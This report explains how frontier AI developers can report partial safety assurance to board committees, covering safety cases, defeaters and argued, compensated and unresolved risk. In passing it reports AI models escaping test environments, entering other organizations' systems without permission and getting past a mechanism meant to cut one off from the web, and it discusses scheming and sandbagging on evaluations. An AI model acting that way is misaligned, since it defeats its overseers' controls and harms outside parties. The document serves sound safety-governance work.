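# How frontier AI developers should report partial and unresolved safety assurance to their boards

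## Safety cases and the board committees that now receive them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe enough for its intended use, and the answer is usually mixed. The company may have good evidence that the model can do little harm in one area, but lack that evidence in another and rely on safeguards instead, such as filters that block certain requests. There may also be dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. In September 2026, six companies promised to send reports on their safety controls to a committee of their boards of directors, whose members will have to interpret these mixed findings without having done any of the testing.

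### What a safety case contains

Engineers in other dangerous industries have an established method for arguing that a system is safe, called a safety case (or assurance case). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the claim is limited to that use and setting, a safety case for a model on a chat website does not show that the same model is safe as an agent with access to a company's passwords.

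The British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and the automotive and healthcare industries later adopted them. AI researchers took them up around 2024, when the UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

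A small invented example shows the parts. A company wants to offer a model through a chat website and worries that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its safety case might run:

- Top claim: offered through this website, the model gives novices no meaningful help toward a biological weapon.
  - Lower claim: the website's filter blocks requests for such help. Evidence: specialists spent two weeks trying to get forbidden answers past the filter, and failed.
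  - Lower claim: nobody can reach the model except through the filter. Evidence: a security firm reviewed the servers and found no other way in.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a claim as a statement about the world that can be true or false, and evidence as a record of an observation or experiment. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence bears on the claim, and why the lower claims together establish the top one. AI safety cases sometimes omit the argument. Feakins and colleagues found one published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

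Writing the argument down also helps people find holes in it. In the example, the top claim doesn't follow even if both lower claims are true, because a patient novice could split the project into fifty innocent-looking biology questions and never send a request that the filter ought to block. To close the gap, the company would have to add a claim that the two lower claims cover every route to the harm, and find evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby ultimately want the higher claim to follow from the lower ones at every step. Where a team can't yet do this, they suggest adding a placeholder claim that amounts to "something missing here", which has no supporting evidence and stays in the case as a reminder.

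A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. The fifty questions are one example. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the specialists may have tested last month's filter, which the company has since retrained. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a user's public demonstration of a trick that gets past the filter. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example of undercutting, engineers had thoroughly validated the tool that judges whether software has passed its tests, but they had done so against the previous version of the software, and the requirements had since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence was worth nothing without more information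 about what had changed.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. AI companies already use the term. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers choose safeguards partly by the level of residual risk they are aiming for, and usually layer several. Confidence is how strongly the evidence and argument justify belief in a claim. People often confuse it with the likelihood of harm, which is a serious mistake in a report to directors.

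### Likelihood of harm and confidence in the estimate

A company could rate two models "low risk" for biological misuse on different evidence. Specialists might have spent two months trying and failing to get dangerous help out of Model A, while Model B only did badly on a multiple-choice biology quiz that took an afternoon. The company's best guess about the risk may still be the same for both.

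Bloomfield and Rushby assess such evidence by asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. In a made-up example, a company's experts think Models A and B each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. Specialists test Model A, while Model B takes only a multiple-choice quiz. A harmless model would pass either test 90 percent of the time. A dangerous model would pass the specialists' test only 5 percent of the time, but it would pass the quiz (by scoring badly) 70 percent of the time, because multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give. Both models pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Model A is dangerous falls to about 0.6 percent, while the chance for Model B falls only to about 8 percent, so the company learned very little from the quiz.

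One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is the difference between the likelihood of the evidence if the claim is true and its likelihood if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. A score of zero means that the evidence does not discriminate between the two cases. The specialists' test scores 0.89 and the quiz scores 0.13. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using numbers and think that "small", "medium" and "large" are enough, provided somebody has asked how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

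This difference affects the estimated risk. Suppose a harmless model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious incident, and a dangerous one has a 1 in 20 chance. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives about 1.3 in 1,000 for Model A and 4.9 in 1,000 for Model B, which is nearly four times as high. A rating based on the most likely figure would miss this difference, because that figure is 1 in 1,000 for both models.

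It also leaves out what to do next. More testing of Model B would take few resources and could change the decision, whereas another month with Model A probably wouldn't. High confidence isn't always good news, since a company can be very sure that a risk is high. The confidence needed depends on the stakes, and several engineering standards set required levels of confidence from 1 for the least critical functions to 4 for the most critical.

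### What directors can and cannot see

Directors meet a few times a year, and most have other jobs. They can't rerun the specialists' test, and few could judge whether two weeks of testing was enough. They rely on a summary from management, which wants to ship the model. That summary can be too optimistic even if nobody lies. Bloomfield and Rushby call confirmation bias a natural hazard of safety cases, because a team building a case for its own system will tend to interpret the evidence in the system's favor. They add that outside review is a good defense but typically happens only occasionally, and mostly late in the process.

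Feakins and colleagues have a related worry about "paper safety", the assurance engineers' term for a safety case written to confirm a decision already made. They argue that AI safety cases are prone to it because most of them justify a release after development has finished, on the ground that testers found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. A director who receives a thick safety case the week before launch has some reason to wonder whether it was written to confirm a decision to release.

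A single overall verdict can hide a weak claim. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, nine of which deserve 99 percent confidence and the tenth only 60 percent. The average is about 95 percent, but the chance that all ten hold is at most 60 percent, because the argument fails if its weakest claim fails. A director who reads "overall risk: low" can't tell from that verdict that there is a weak claim, or which one it is, and so can't ask about it.

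US courts have already considered cases in which boards received no regular safety reports. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of board-level monitoring and reporting, a rule that the law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* traces to the Caremark case. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes two cases in which boards had no such system. After a listeria outbreak at a food company killed three people, shareholders sued the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the board had no committee or reporting process for food safety, even though nobody had shown that the directors had ignored a specific warning. A Delaware court later applied the same reasoning to Boeing, where no board committee was in charge of airplane safety, the directors got no routine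 reports on the subject, and they did not act even after a deadly crash in 2018.

A reporting line would apparently have fixed the fault in those cases, but it would not have guaranteed that the board received useful information. On the day the six AI companies made their promise, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If directors hear only from those executives, such warnings may never reach them.

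### The White House Accord

The promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).) It followed a series of incidents in which models escaped the companies' test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

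The text is short, about a page plus signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the named areas, and the controls must also keep models from breaking into technical systems.
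2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the teams running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

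Board committees are the new audience for safety cases, and in principle they have several sources of information. This partly addresses the worry about management's summary, because an outside auditor's report can reach directors without an executive rewriting it first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed this part of the deal, telling reporters that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

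The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may one day make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the accord to reporters as only "a start". Other rules determine who approves a risk report inside a company and what the company must by statute tell regulators.

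The accord also leaves the form of the reports open. It gives the committee a right to receive them and a duty to see problems fixed, but it does not specify what a report must contain, how it should express confidence or whether it must list what remains unknown. A company could keep the promise by sending its directors either a full safety case or a one-page summary with every item marked green.

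The accord requires the internal team and the outside auditor to find out whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but this does not establish how much risk remains. Such checks are still useful. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got past an internal mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. An auditor who tested that mechanism hard enough might have caught the weakness. But a control can operate as intended while the risk stays high, because its designers overlooked an important route to harm. The filter in the chat website example would pass this kind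 of audit, and the novice with fifty questions would still get through. Directors have to ask how much risk remains, because the accord does not oblige anyone to tell them.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed some, which the White House published that evening. (SpaceX took xAI's place in the list, since xAI is now part of it.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

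| Date | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

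The board meeting has the softest wording of the five. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review the company's compliance with the accord. Compliance is narrower than risk, so a committee could complete its review by confirming only that the team exists and that the auditor has a contract.

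The order of the deadlines makes it more likely that a committee will have little evidence at its first meeting. A company that hires its auditor on the last day of December has one month before the committee is due to meet, and, as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards for controls are due on the same day as the meeting. Some committees may therefore meet without outside findings and before anyone has tested a control against the standards. In that case, the directors will learn almost everything from management, and how management writes its reports will matter a great deal.

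### Argued, compensated and unresolved

One way to report a model's risk is to divide the verdict into three categories: argued, compensated and unresolved. Risk is argued when evidence and reasoning support the conclusion that it is low, and no open defeater could overturn that conclusion. Risk is compensated when the intended argument is incomplete and the company relies on a safeguard instead. Risk is unresolved when it is neither argued nor compensated, including when nobody can yet estimate it.

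The chat website could have risks of all three kinds. If the security review was thorough and recent, the risk that someone bypasses the filter to reach the model is argued. The company has no argument that the filter stops a novice who splits up the questions, but it might have staff who review each account's history for suspicious patterns. If that review is reliable enough, the risk is compensated. If users will soon be able to connect the model to laboratory software that nobody has tested it with, the risk from that combination is unresolved, however low anyone guesses it to be. Directors who see these three entries know which risks to question, which they couldn't tell from a single rating of "low" for the whole product.

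Each heading draws on established practice. The standard for argued risk is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a justified belief, which must survive a thorough search for defeaters. The idea of compensated risk comes from security and financial auditing, where an organization that cannot meet a required control may rely on another that does the same job. The unresolved heading is where the summary lists the gaps that Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to acknowledge.

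No AI standard appears to prescribe this combination of three categories, or any equivalent split, for board reports. Deutscher notes that the startup AIUC released a standard for auditing AI in 2025, with input from several AI companies. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and they could settle on a common format for board reports as part of that work. For the meetings due by January 31, each company will choose its own format.

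## Sorting risk into argued, compensated and unresolved

A company sorting its risks this way should start from the ways its model could cause harm. If it starts from the evidence it already has, it will tend to list the dangers it happened to test for, and will then find that it has evidence about most of them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method meant to counter this habit, in which the people writing a safety case look for ways the system may not be safe.

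### Listing scenarios and attaching claims

A threat scenario describes who or what causes a harm, how it happens, and how bad the result is. The near equivalent in safety standards is a "hazardous event", which Feakins and colleagues match to what AI researchers call a threat model.

The company first has to decide how much harm counts as severe, because two teams with different thresholds would draw up different lists of risks for the same model. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the safety case never defined severe harm. They had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of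 casualties from a single incident.

Some scenarios cause no direct damage. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model, or staff overreliance on AI, weakens the company's defenses and a later model exploits the weakness. The list should include these pathways too and note which scenarios they make more likely.

Beside each scenario, the team writes the claims meant to show that it is unlikely. For the chat website, the claim that nobody can reach the model except through the filter supports nearly every misuse scenario, so an error in that claim would undermine many entries. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends checking for gaps that several lines of argument share.

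The matching usually leaves some scenarios and claims unpaired. The team can immediately record any scenario without claims as unresolved. It should probably remove any claim that belongs to no scenario. Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety arguments grow because people include material "just in case", and extra claims also inflate any count of how much the company has argued.

### Written tests for each category

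The team should write down its tests before applying them, because people who want to launch a product will otherwise classify most of their risks as argued. Every scenario starts as unresolved and leaves that category only by passing a test.

To count as argued, a scenario needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Does every claim it depends on have evidence, and a written reason why the evidence supports the claim?
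2. Do the claims together cover every route to the harm that anyone has thought of?
3. Has somebody searched for defeaters, and are the ones still open too small to overturn the conclusion, even added together?
4. Do the claims and evidence concern this model, in this use, at this date?

A scenario that fails may still count as compensated, if the answers here are all yes:

1. Has the company written down which part of the argument is missing?
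2. Does a named safeguard act against this scenario, and is it running now?
3. Has somebody tested the safeguard against this scenario?
4. Would the safeguard still work if the doubtful claim turned out to be false?

How much risk reduction to credit to a safeguard that passes is a separate and harder question.

The test for argued risk applies to the remaining doubts added together, as well as to each one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, grade the doubts left in a safety case as significant, minor or negligible. A significant doubt carries too much risk by itself, so the team must remove or reduce it, not just record it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but several together may exceed it. Negligible doubts stay below it even as a group. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of self-driving cars, whose vision systems can misread a scene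 for many reasons, each very rare, that together cause failures quite often. A claim with thirty minor doubts may therefore fail the test for argued risk, even though a reviewer considering each doubt separately would have accepted them all.

When the safety argument for a scenario depends on several claims, the scenario takes the category of the weakest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to whole safety cases, so if one claim lacks support, every claim that depends on it does too, including the top-level claim. But if either of two claims would be enough on its own to rule out the scenario, the scenario can take the category of the stronger one, provided the same mistake wouldn't invalidate both.

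The unresolved entries will include risks the company has measured and found to be high, as well as risks nobody can estimate. These call for different responses, so each entry should record which kind of risk it covers.

### Owners and triggers

Each entry needs a named owner. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established industries a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and a hazard log tracks what still needs attention. The fatal loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed that such a log does little good if nobody acts on its open entries. Argued entries need owners too, because arguments go out of date.

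The owner of an entry may also not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers should record what they do not understand about a safety case and whether it matters. This record differs from the list of unresolved risks, because a director might not understand a sound argument about server security, or might easily follow a flawed one. The paper also sets out tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

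Finally, the owner writes down what would move the entry to another category. Doing this in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news when it comes. For the chat website, part of the register might look like this:

| Scenario | Category and reason | Owner | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches the model without passing the filter | Argued: a recent security review found no other way in | Head of security | A new server or access route makes it unresolved until someone reviews it |
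| A novice splits a weapons project into innocent-looking questions | Compensated: no argument that the filter stops this, but staff review account histories | Head of user safety | A review backlog of more than two days makes it unresolved; a filter that catches split requests in testing could make it argued |
| A user connects the model to laboratory software | Unresolved: nobody has tested the combination | Head of biosecurity | Specialist tests that find no meaningful help could make it argued |

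### Borderline cases

Some claims that hold for today's model may not hold for the next one. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro addresses this with alert thresholds. If a model stays below the threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach that capability either. The outside reviewers were uneasy about relying on such a claim for long. DeepMind's safety case depends partly on the model lacking situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, but that ability and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. The company is therefore working to build many of the capabilities that could undermine its case. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behavior would invalidate the case.

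If a company claims that a model lacks an ability, it can sensibly record the claim as "argued" for a named version until a stated date. The entry goes back to "unresolved" when the date passes, or sooner if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools. The date should be close if the company is training for that ability.

A planned safeguard does not count until it is in place, however firm the plan. If the website opens in January and staff start reviewing account histories in March, the risk from split-up questions is unresolved for those two months. The company could delay the launch or, until the reviews begin, admit only customers whose identity it has checked. A safeguard may also cover only some users. If staff review paying accounts but not free ones, the team should split the entry in two, because the risk differs between the groups.

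The hardest case to notice is an evaluation that no longer distinguishes between models. Suppose a company treats a low score on a laboratory troubleshooting test as evidence that a model can't help a novice. Every model of the past two years has scored close to zero, including one that specialists later found to be quite helpful, and the newest model scores zero too. If dangerous models score zero just as often as safe ones, this result is even weaker evidence than the multiple-choice quiz, though it looks reassuring. A test can also be so easy that every model gets nearly full marks. A high score then can't show that a model is dangerous, and the company can no longer use the test to rule the danger out. In both situations the company has lost its evidence for the claim, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the model. The claim is unresolved until the team finds a better test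 or a safeguard that passes.

### Undeveloped goals and assurance deficits

Safety engineers already have ways to mark an unfinished argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a notation for drawing a safety case as a diagram. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, and references to evidence go in circles. A hollow diamond under a rectangle marks an undeveloped goal, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines as a claim that the author has intentionally left undeveloped. On a diagram for the chat website, the claim that the filter stops a novice who splits up the questions would have a diamond under it.

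The diamond symbol marks a gap in the argument but doesn't give the reason for it. The team may have run out of time, or it may be that nobody knows how to finish the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think missing parts are tolerable while a team is building a case, but would be "catastrophic" in the final evaluation. A company that has to decide on a launch date can't always wait until every gap is closed. It can at least check whether a safeguard covers each gap, and report those without one as unresolved.

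An earlier edition, Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), advises authors who find that the evidence for a claim is missing or doesn't quite cover it to look for more. If they find none, they should restate the claim so that the evidence supports it, then work back up through every claim that depends on it. On the chat website, "the filter blocks requests for such help" might become "the filter blocked everything that specialists tried in two weeks". The new claim is true, but the top claim no longer follows from it. Restating the claim is useful because it shows how many of the claims above it are affected. A team that weakens the lower claim but leaves the top one unchanged has made its case worse.

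Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. Every real safety case has some. They consider a deficit acceptable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if finding it would barely weaken the rest of the argument.

They illustrate this with an insulin pump. The argument for the pump relies on a design document, which a word processor could in principle have corrupted. Nobody has reported such faults in the software, and tests on the finished pump would reveal a mismatch anyway, so the team can tolerate this deficit on either ground. The case is different for a website whose filter specialists have tested only in English. Filters can perform badly in languages that their training barely covered, so tests in other languages are quite likely to reveal problems, and the argument for the website depends heavily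 on the filter. Neither ground justifies tolerating this deficit, so the claim is not yet argued.

The same paper lists four things a team can do about a deficit. It can change the system's design, change how people operate the system, add an independent source of evidence to the argument, or strengthen the existing evidence. The paper's example of a design change is a hardware backup for cases where nobody can show with enough confidence that the software is safe. This is compensation, though the paper doesn't call it that. Better evidence can make the original claim argued, whereas a backup leaves the gap in the argument and adds protection in case the software fails. Directors should know which of these the company chose, because a backup can also fail.

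### A fraction of what?

Directors will want to know how much of the risk the company has dealt with. A percentage is the natural answer, but it is hard to decide what total to measure it against.

Suppose a safety case has 40 lowest-level claims, and the team classes 34 (85 percent) as argued, 4 as compensated and 2 as unresolved. The claims cover ten scenarios, each of which takes the category of its weakest claim, so only five scenarios are argued, three are compensated and two are unresolved. The team estimates the combined annual probability of an incident above its harm threshold at 0.0001 for the argued scenarios, 0.0003 for the compensated ones, and between 0.0001 and 0.0096 for the unresolved ones.

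The total is then between 0.0005 and 0.01 a year, or between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. The unresolved scenarios make up 20 percent of the total at the low end (0.0001 of 0.0005) and 96 percent at the high end (0.0096 of 0.01).

| Denominator | Argued | Compensated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 claims | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 scenarios | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability of harm, low end (0.0005 a year) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
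| Probability of harm, high end (0.01 a year) | 1% | 3% | 96% |

So management could correctly tell the board that it has argued 85 percent, 50 percent or 1 percent of the risk. The argued share of probability falls from 20 percent to 1 percent because the total probability has grown twentyfold while the argued scenarios have stayed the same.

The number of claims is the easiest denominator to obtain but the least reliable, because it depends on how the author writes. Under the 2011 GSN standard, authors should put only one claim in each box, so "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" becomes two. This is good drafting, but if the team splits each of its 34 argued claims, it has 68 argued claims out of 74, or 92 percent, without any new evidence. A count also gives every claim equal weight, though claims differ enormously in importance. In the standard's sample diagram,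 one claim is that the probability of a hazard is below one in a million per year, and the claim beside it is that the probability of another hazard is below one in a thousand.

A more basic objection follows from the rule that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, under which the top claim is unsupported as long as it needs even one unresolved claim. A company that has argued 34 of its 40 claims has done a lot of work, but it hasn't argued 85 percent of the conclusion that its model is safe, because the rule doesn't allow a conclusion to be partly supported.

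Scenarios are a better unit for directors because each one describes something that could happen to somebody, and because adding extra claims can't raise the score. But a team can still change the count by splitting "misuse by a novice" into biological, chemical and computer attacks, and a very unlikely scenario counts as much as a likely one.

Probability of harm doesn't have these faults. If the team splits a scenario in two, the parts add up to the same probability as before. (Adding probabilities overcounts when one incident fits two scenarios, but the error is small when the figures are this low.) Feakins and colleagues point out that weighting each scenario by the damage it would do runs into a problem with very large harms. The severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh every other entry. Estimating the chance of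 crossing a fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it treats a bad accident and a catastrophe alike. A company worried about both can use two thresholds and report each separately.

The serious weakness of probability is that the company needs an estimate for every scenario, including those it understands least. The team in the example could put a ceiling of 0.0096 on its unresolved scenarios, but teams often can't set one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had this problem with a safety case for cyberattacks, part of which relied on monitoring to detect any new type of AI-enabled attack within a day. They supposed that some doubt remained about whether the monitoring was fast enough. Their method then required them to estimate how likely an attack was to go undetected for longer, and how much harm it would do. Nobody had seen attacks of this kind, so nobody could say much about either. Where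 the company would have to invent a ceiling, the entry should read "no estimate". The company should also tell directors that it then can't calculate any share of the total risk.

### Scenarios missing from the list

None of these denominators accounts for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Such a scenario has no claims, doesn't appear in the count of scenarios, and adds nothing to the total probability. Even the pessimistic figure of 1 in 100 covers only the ten scenarios on the list.

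Safety engineers have long known that they can't prove a list of hazards complete. In the introductory example in SCSC's standard, the argument that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated all hazards depends on the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". GSN defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that an argument that works through a list of hazards shows only that the people who made it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

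The review of DeepMind's case points to risks that a list can miss. DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities under the headings of misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong aims). The reviewers noticed that this could miss combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They also questioned DeepMind's theory that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved concealment, and an AI agent with access to similar systems could presumably cause the same damage by mistake.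 A list made up only of stealthy scenarios would leave out that risk.

A company can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by asking outsiders to draw up their own list before they see the company's. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and checking how many turn up both times. If the company lists ten scenarios, the outsiders list eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, which suggests that about six are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will have read the same papers and thought of the same dangers. The estimate also doesn't show how bad the missing scenarios are. It is still better than a percentage, which implies that no scenarios are missing.

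### Percentages, counts and ranges

There are still decent reasons to report a percentage. Calculating one requires someone to list all 40 claims and categorize each, which is worth doing even if nobody looks at the result. A percentage also lets directors compare quarters. If the argued share of a fixed list rises from 70 to 85 percent, the team has finished some arguments. If the share then stays at 85 percent for a year, a director can ask why.

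The comparison fails when the list changes, as a good list will. Suppose outside reviewers find new scenarios that add three unresolved claims. The argued share drops from 85 percent to 79 percent (34 out of 43), although the model is no more dangerous than before and the company understands it better. A target of 85 percent would therefore give a manager a reason not to invite the reviewers.

The percentage of claims argued can also stay the same after the most valuable work. Suppose six months of testing lower the ceiling on risk from the unresolved scenarios from 0.0096 to 0.0006 a year. Neither of the two unresolved claims changes category, so the company has still argued 85 percent of its claims, but the highest total risk consistent with the estimates has fallen from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,000. The unresolved share of total risk can also rise when the total falls. If the company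 strengthens a safeguard and cuts the compensated risk from 0.0003 to 0.0001, the unresolved share at the low end of the estimates rises from 20 to 33 percent, even though no risk has increased.

Counts and ranges avoid most of these problems. "34 argued, 4 compensated, 2 unresolved" gives directors two items to ask about by name, and "between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100 a year" shows how much the estimate depends on those two, since they account for the whole spread. A wide range is hard to chart or compare with a target, and readers will be tempted to remember whichever end suits them, but a board would still be better off with the counts and the range. The safety team can keep a percentage for tracking its own progress, as long as it freezes the list of scenarios for each period and reports new ones separately, so that people are never penalized for finding them.

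## Searching for objections and recording those left open

A risk counts as argued only if somebody has searched for objections and found none strong enough to overturn the conclusion. Any team can say it has searched, so a director can judge that claim only by knowing how people searched and what happened to the objections they found.

### What happens to a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, handles objections. The procedure begins when anyone working on the case attaches a doubt, which can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The affected claim and every claim above it then count as unsupported until somebody has investigated the doubt. A case with such doubts is "open", and nobody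 should rely on its conclusion yet.

The investigator either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific objection, then gathers evidence for and against it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who has installed a new light. The case for the light is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A skeptic objects that a light can work today and fail next week. The bulb is an LED, which answers part of the objection, but nobody has evidence about how long the switch and the wiring will last. The skeptic was right, so the team has to extend the case to cover the future.

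An investigation can end in several ways:

- **The team refutes the doubt.** The claim regains its support, and the refutation stays on file for the next person with the same worry.
- **The doubt proves right, and the team changes something.** It can repair the system, narrow the claim, or add a monitor that catches the dangerous condition while the system is running.
- **The team keeps the doubt as a residual doubt.** It must then assess how likely the trouble is and how bad it would be, and explain why that is tolerable.

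A successful objection leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't usually show that it is false, so the accurate thing to tell directors is that the developer no longer knows whether the claim is true.

A doubt that the team accepts without refuting is called a residual doubt. The logic of Assurance 2.0 counts it as false, so the claims above it regain their support and the case can close. Hardly any case would be finished without some such rule. But a director who sees only the top claim can't tell whether the team refuted all of, say, thirty doubts or refuted ten and accepted twenty.

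### Whether a frontier developer can meet the standard

A finished case is supposed to give "indefeasible" confidence in its top claim. This means the people judging it are confident that the claim is true and that no credible doubt, overlooked or unresolved, would change their minds.

The word "credible" makes the standard achievable. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) point out in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that a list of defeaters, like a list of hazards, can never be complete. An indefeasible case therefore only has to survive the objections that informed people would take seriously, once a real effort has been made to find them.

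A developer could plausibly meet this standard for some narrow claims, such as the claim that nobody can reach the chat website's model except through the filter. That claim concerns a limited number of servers and accounts, and security engineers know a lot about how outsiders get in.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are much harder to support. The model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and unless the developer can rule this out, a low score shows only the least that the model can do. The amount of testing required is also a problem. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can do this by testing a system purely from the outside.

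Barrett and colleagues identify a further obstacle, contextual doubt, which comes from outside the safety case and is beyond the developer's control. Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt all concern the case itself: gaps in its logic, weaknesses in its evidence, or reasoning that is valid on paper but unsound in the actual conditions of use. As an example of contextual doubt, another company might release a free model that is very good at planning laboratory work. Although the chat website hasn't changed, an answer that was harmless last week could now supply the missing piece of a weapons project. The developer can't remove this doubt before launch, but it can watch for such releases and decide in advance how to respond. Barrett and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary, but the category seems worth having because a team that examines only its own documents will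 miss these doubts.

Frontier developers probably can't currently reach indefeasible confidence in the claims that matter most. The risks those claims cover belong under "compensated" or "unresolved", however good the test results look.

### Why 18 out of 20 is not 90 percent

In eliminative argumentation, a team lists the reasons a system might not be safe and tries to eliminate them one by one, rather than building the usual case that it is safe. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting the reasons to think it false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted this idea for software in *Eliminative Induction*.

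Their method of searching is simple enough for any team to copy. They ask what would show each claim to be false, why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and, for each step in the argument, when the premises could be true and the conclusion still wrong. For the chat website, a team might ask the last question about the step from "specialists failed to get past the filter in two weeks" to "novices will fail". Novices know less, but the conclusion could still be wrong because there may be thousands of them and they have all year to try.

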